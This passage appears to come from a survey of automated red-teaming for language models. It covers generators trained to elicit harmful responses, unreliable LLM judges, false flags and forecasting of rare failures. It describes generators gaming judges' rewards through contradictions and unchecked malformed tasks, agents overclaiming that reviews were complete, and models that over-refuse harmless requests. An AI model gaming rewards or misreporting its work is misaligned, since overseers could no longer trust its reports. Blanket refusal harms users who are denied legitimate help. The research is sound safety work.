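In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used a hate-speech classifier as the judge. A generator trained only on the judge's score soon repeated a few requests that worked, a collapse like those in the previous section. They then added a reward for requests that differed in wording and meaning from all earlier ones. When the target was a small text-completion model, the new generator drew about as many toxic responses as the first, using much more varied requests. When the targets were trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic responses than the first. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the outcome, so the experiment doesn't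 show how many of these responses people would have called toxic.

Newer systems train the target at the same time as the generator. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both parts. The generator rewrites existing requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, to make it harder to tell which kind they are. A judging model then decides whether the request and the response are each harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The generator scores if the target gives a harmful response or refuses a harmless request.

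Liu and colleagues prove that the target responds safely to every request if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither part can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A response counts as safe if the judge gives it a score of at least zero, so the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy.

### Which failures are learnable

A failure is learnable if it recurs, people agree that it is a failure, and training can remove it without making the target refuse harmless requests. The last condition matters because a target that refuses everything never gives a harmful response.

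Self-RedTeam mostly met that condition. The table shows results for three of the five models that Liu and colleagues trained, including a Llama model whose safety training had been removed.

| Model | Harmful responses to disguised harmful requests | Disguised harmless requests answered | Undisguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% → 37% | 99% → 97% | 96% → 96% |
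| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% → 21% | 98% → 94% | 92% → 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99% → 24% | 99% → 81% | 99% → 92% |

An earlier method, LLM-LAT, removed nearly all harmful responses from the ordinary Llama model, but the model then answered 0.4% of undisguised harmless requests, down from 92%.

*MAGIC* (2026) also includes a reward meant to prevent blanket refusal. But the paper counts responses that its judge labels "controversial" as harmful, so some of the failures it finds are failures only under a strict standard. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the generator and the target have goals that differ but are not exactly opposite, and gives each its own reward.

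### Four kinds of false find

Suppose a generator is testing a bakery's assistant, which must answer product questions and must not give medical advice. The generator could report four kinds of findings that are not learnable failures.

| False find | Invented example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare unlucky sample | The assistant gives the wrong closing time once in a thousand attempts | Repeat the request |
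| Judge's mistake | The assistant declines to suggest a dose of medicine and explains why, and the judge flags the topic | Ask a second judge or people |
| Unclear rules | A customer asks whether a loaf suits a diabetic, which could be a product question or a medical one | Measure agreement between raters |
| Impossible demand | One rule says to name the flour supplier on request, and another keeps suppliers secret | Look for one acceptable response |

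Repeating a request shows how often the target fails on it. Twenty more attempts will almost certainly produce another failure if the failure rate is 30%, but have only a 2% chance of doing so if the rate is one in a thousand.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response to each request, the judge flagged its responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, the judge flagged at least one response to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

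One automatic judge scored all of these responses, so some of the flags are probably false. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 will flag at least one response in 63% of such tests, even when the target never fails. A developer should therefore record the share of attempts that fail, not just whether any did.

### How false flags outnumber real failures

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of the responses are real failures. The judge catches all 100, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. About two thirds of the 298 flagged responses are then false positives, even though the judge classifies 98% of all responses correctly.

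If a second judge had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would wrongly accept only about four of the 198 false finds, and 96% of the remaining finds would be real. If it repeated half of the first judge's mistakes, about half of the remaining finds would still be false.

If the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, training the generator can raise the 2%, as it raised the share of coin flips in the previous section's example.

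### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Some of a judge's mistakes are random. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two answers to each of 500 prompts several times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Between runs, 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes mostly cancelled out. Close calls changed most often, with changes in 43% of prompts that had been exact ties but only about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

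This judge's average is much more reliable than its individual verdicts, and a red-team generator learns from individual verdicts.

Another judge was more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged reports from AI agents that had left part of a review undone. It classified each report by whether the agent disclosed the gap, didn't mention it, or claimed that the review was complete. Over eight repeats, it gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of 774 reports. The judge was newer than Yorke's and its categories were more definite, and either difference could explain the higher consistency.

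Rerunning a judge reveals its random errors but not its consistent ones. When Yorke gave GPT-4.1 fewer instructions and told it to give only its verdict, with no reasoning, reruns changed 5.6% of the outcomes. But 41.6% of the outcomes differed from those under the original instructions, mainly because the judge called many more ties.

### Mistakes that judges share

Finding consistent errors requires human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

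The selection left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right, so the judges' accuracy on all responses would be much higher. But a generator earns its reward from flagged responses, so accuracy on those is more relevant. Some of the disagreement may also come from different standards. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if it went along with a harmful request, even if its instructions would not have worked.

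Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign that they were right. On some kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. One judge was right on only 17% of the responses that all the others misclassified. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting the request as a failure. This makes it more likely that at least one is a real failure, though it helps less if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

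These results weaken one of Liu and colleagues' arguments that Self-RedTeam's gains are real, which is that judges not used in training also rated fewer responses as harmful afterwards. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the target merely learned to satisfy one judge, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that several judges share. One of those judges was the HarmBench classifier, which is among the four that did poorly in the human audit.

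The direction of a judge's mistakes also matters. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses and found 43 false alarms and only 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a safer alternative. Training on these flags would penalise some of the most helpful refusals.

A written rubric can reduce such errors. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 150 pairs of responses in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better response 54% of the time without a rubric and 75% of the time with one. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 36% to 75%. Even with a rubric, the best judge tested was wrong on 16% of the pairs.

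### When the rules are unclear

Judges can also disagree because the rules have more than one reasonable reading. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They then asked three models whether responses from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour.

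Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42, which indicates moderate agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the target supplied one. The judge o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules.

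Rerunning one judge would not reveal that a rule is ambiguous. Several raters have to judge the response independently and give their reasons. If they understand the response in the same way but disagree about the rule, the developer needs to clarify the rule before training on the response. Otherwise, the target model learns one judge's interpretation.

### Demands that no response could meet

Some requests make two rules conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Answering breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

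A single acceptable response shows that a demand can be met. A developer can look for one by collecting very different responses and having raters check each. By majority vote of the judges, the responses from all five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% of the requests where those responses differed most, and on 0.7% of the requests where they differed least. When five very different responses all fail, the rules themselves may be at fault, although an acceptable sixth response could still exist.

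The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If an objection from any one of the three judges is enough, all five responses failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests.

A red-team reward can favour requests that no response can satisfy. Suppose Self-RedTeam's judge labels a request harmless but labels every real answer to it harmful, and each part of the reward is worth one point. If the target refuses, it gets +1 for a harmless response and −1 for refusing a harmless request. If it answers, it gets −1 for a harmful response and +1 for not refusing. Its total is 0 either way, compared with +2 for handling an ordinary request well. The generator's score is the negative of the target's, so it gets 0 for this request and −2 for the ordinary one. The generator therefore scores higher by finding contradictions in the judge's labels than by writing sound requests that the target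 can handle.

### J-Zero

Judges also grade ordinary open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter or planning a trip. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, reward a generator when the solver's responses to such tasks get low scores:

reward = 1 − average judged score − repetition penalty

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward for a correctly formatted task can't fall below zero. A malformed task receives −1 minus the penalty, but a task counts as malformed only if it lacks the required tags. The generator is instructed to write a self-contained request, but the loop doesn't check whether it has. A request to summarise "the letter below" passes even if there is no letter. If the judge gives every response 0.1, the generator receives 0.9, ignoring the repetition penalty.

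A later selection step reduces this problem. After training the generator, Chu and colleagues have it write a large pool of tasks, and the solver trains only on those whose responses vary most in score. If every response to the missing-letter task gets 0.1, the spread is zero and the method discards the task. The method would probably keep a task with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but that task earns the generator only 0.5. The generator's reward therefore favours some tasks that the solver never uses. The selection step also doesn't distinguish differences in quality from differences in how well responses suit the judge's preferences.

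Yu and colleagues note that difficulty is poorly defined in open-ended tasks. A low score is therefore at least as ambiguous as a low pass rate.

J-Zero also retrains the judge in each round, on pairs of responses ranked without using the judge's own scores. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer is labeled better than the generator's answer to the same task. In the other half, an answer assembled from solved subtasks is labeled better than the solver's direct answer. In a check of these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, the solver's answer won 88% of decided cases against the generator's in the first round and about 66% later. The assembled answer won only 21% of cases in the first round, and more than half only from the fourth round on. Many of the labels used to train the judge were therefore probably wrong early in training.

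The method still worked well for Qwen models. After ten rounds, a 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and 20.8 on open-ended ones, compared with 49.6 and 12.7 for *R-Zero*. With the judge frozen, the averages were 52.7 and 16.4. A Llama model gained much less, rising from 44.1 to 46.0 on checkable benchmarks and from 17.0 to 17.3 on open-ended ones. Other models graded the open-ended benchmarks, so those scores may contain some of the same biases.

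### Failures too rare to repeat

Requiring failures to recur may discard the most serious ones. A failure that occurs once in a million responses will almost never appear twice in testing, but a target that answers a million requests a day will produce it about once a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that severe behaviours may be too rare to sample directly.

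Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to estimate the risk of rare bad responses in real use, where there are many more requests. For each request, they measure the probability of a bad response, which can be above zero even if every sampled response is fine. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they rescale the ten highest values, fit a line to them, and extend it to the number of requests expected in real use.

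Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the single most dangerous request, 72% of the forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. The method assumes that the test requests resemble those in real use, and a forecast based on ten values can change a lot with the choice of test set.

Keeping every flagged response for training would not solve the problem either. If one response in 10,000 is a real failure and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the rest, only about one in 200 flagged responses is a real failure. People would have to check the flagged responses, starting with those that would do the most harm if real.

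A confirmed severe failure deserves attention even if it never recurs, but a rare one is hard to train on with ordinary reinforcement learning. If a request fails once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains a failure less than 0.1% of the time, so GRPO almost never gets a signal. Training on related requests may be more useful, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A failure too rare to train on under one wording may be common under another.
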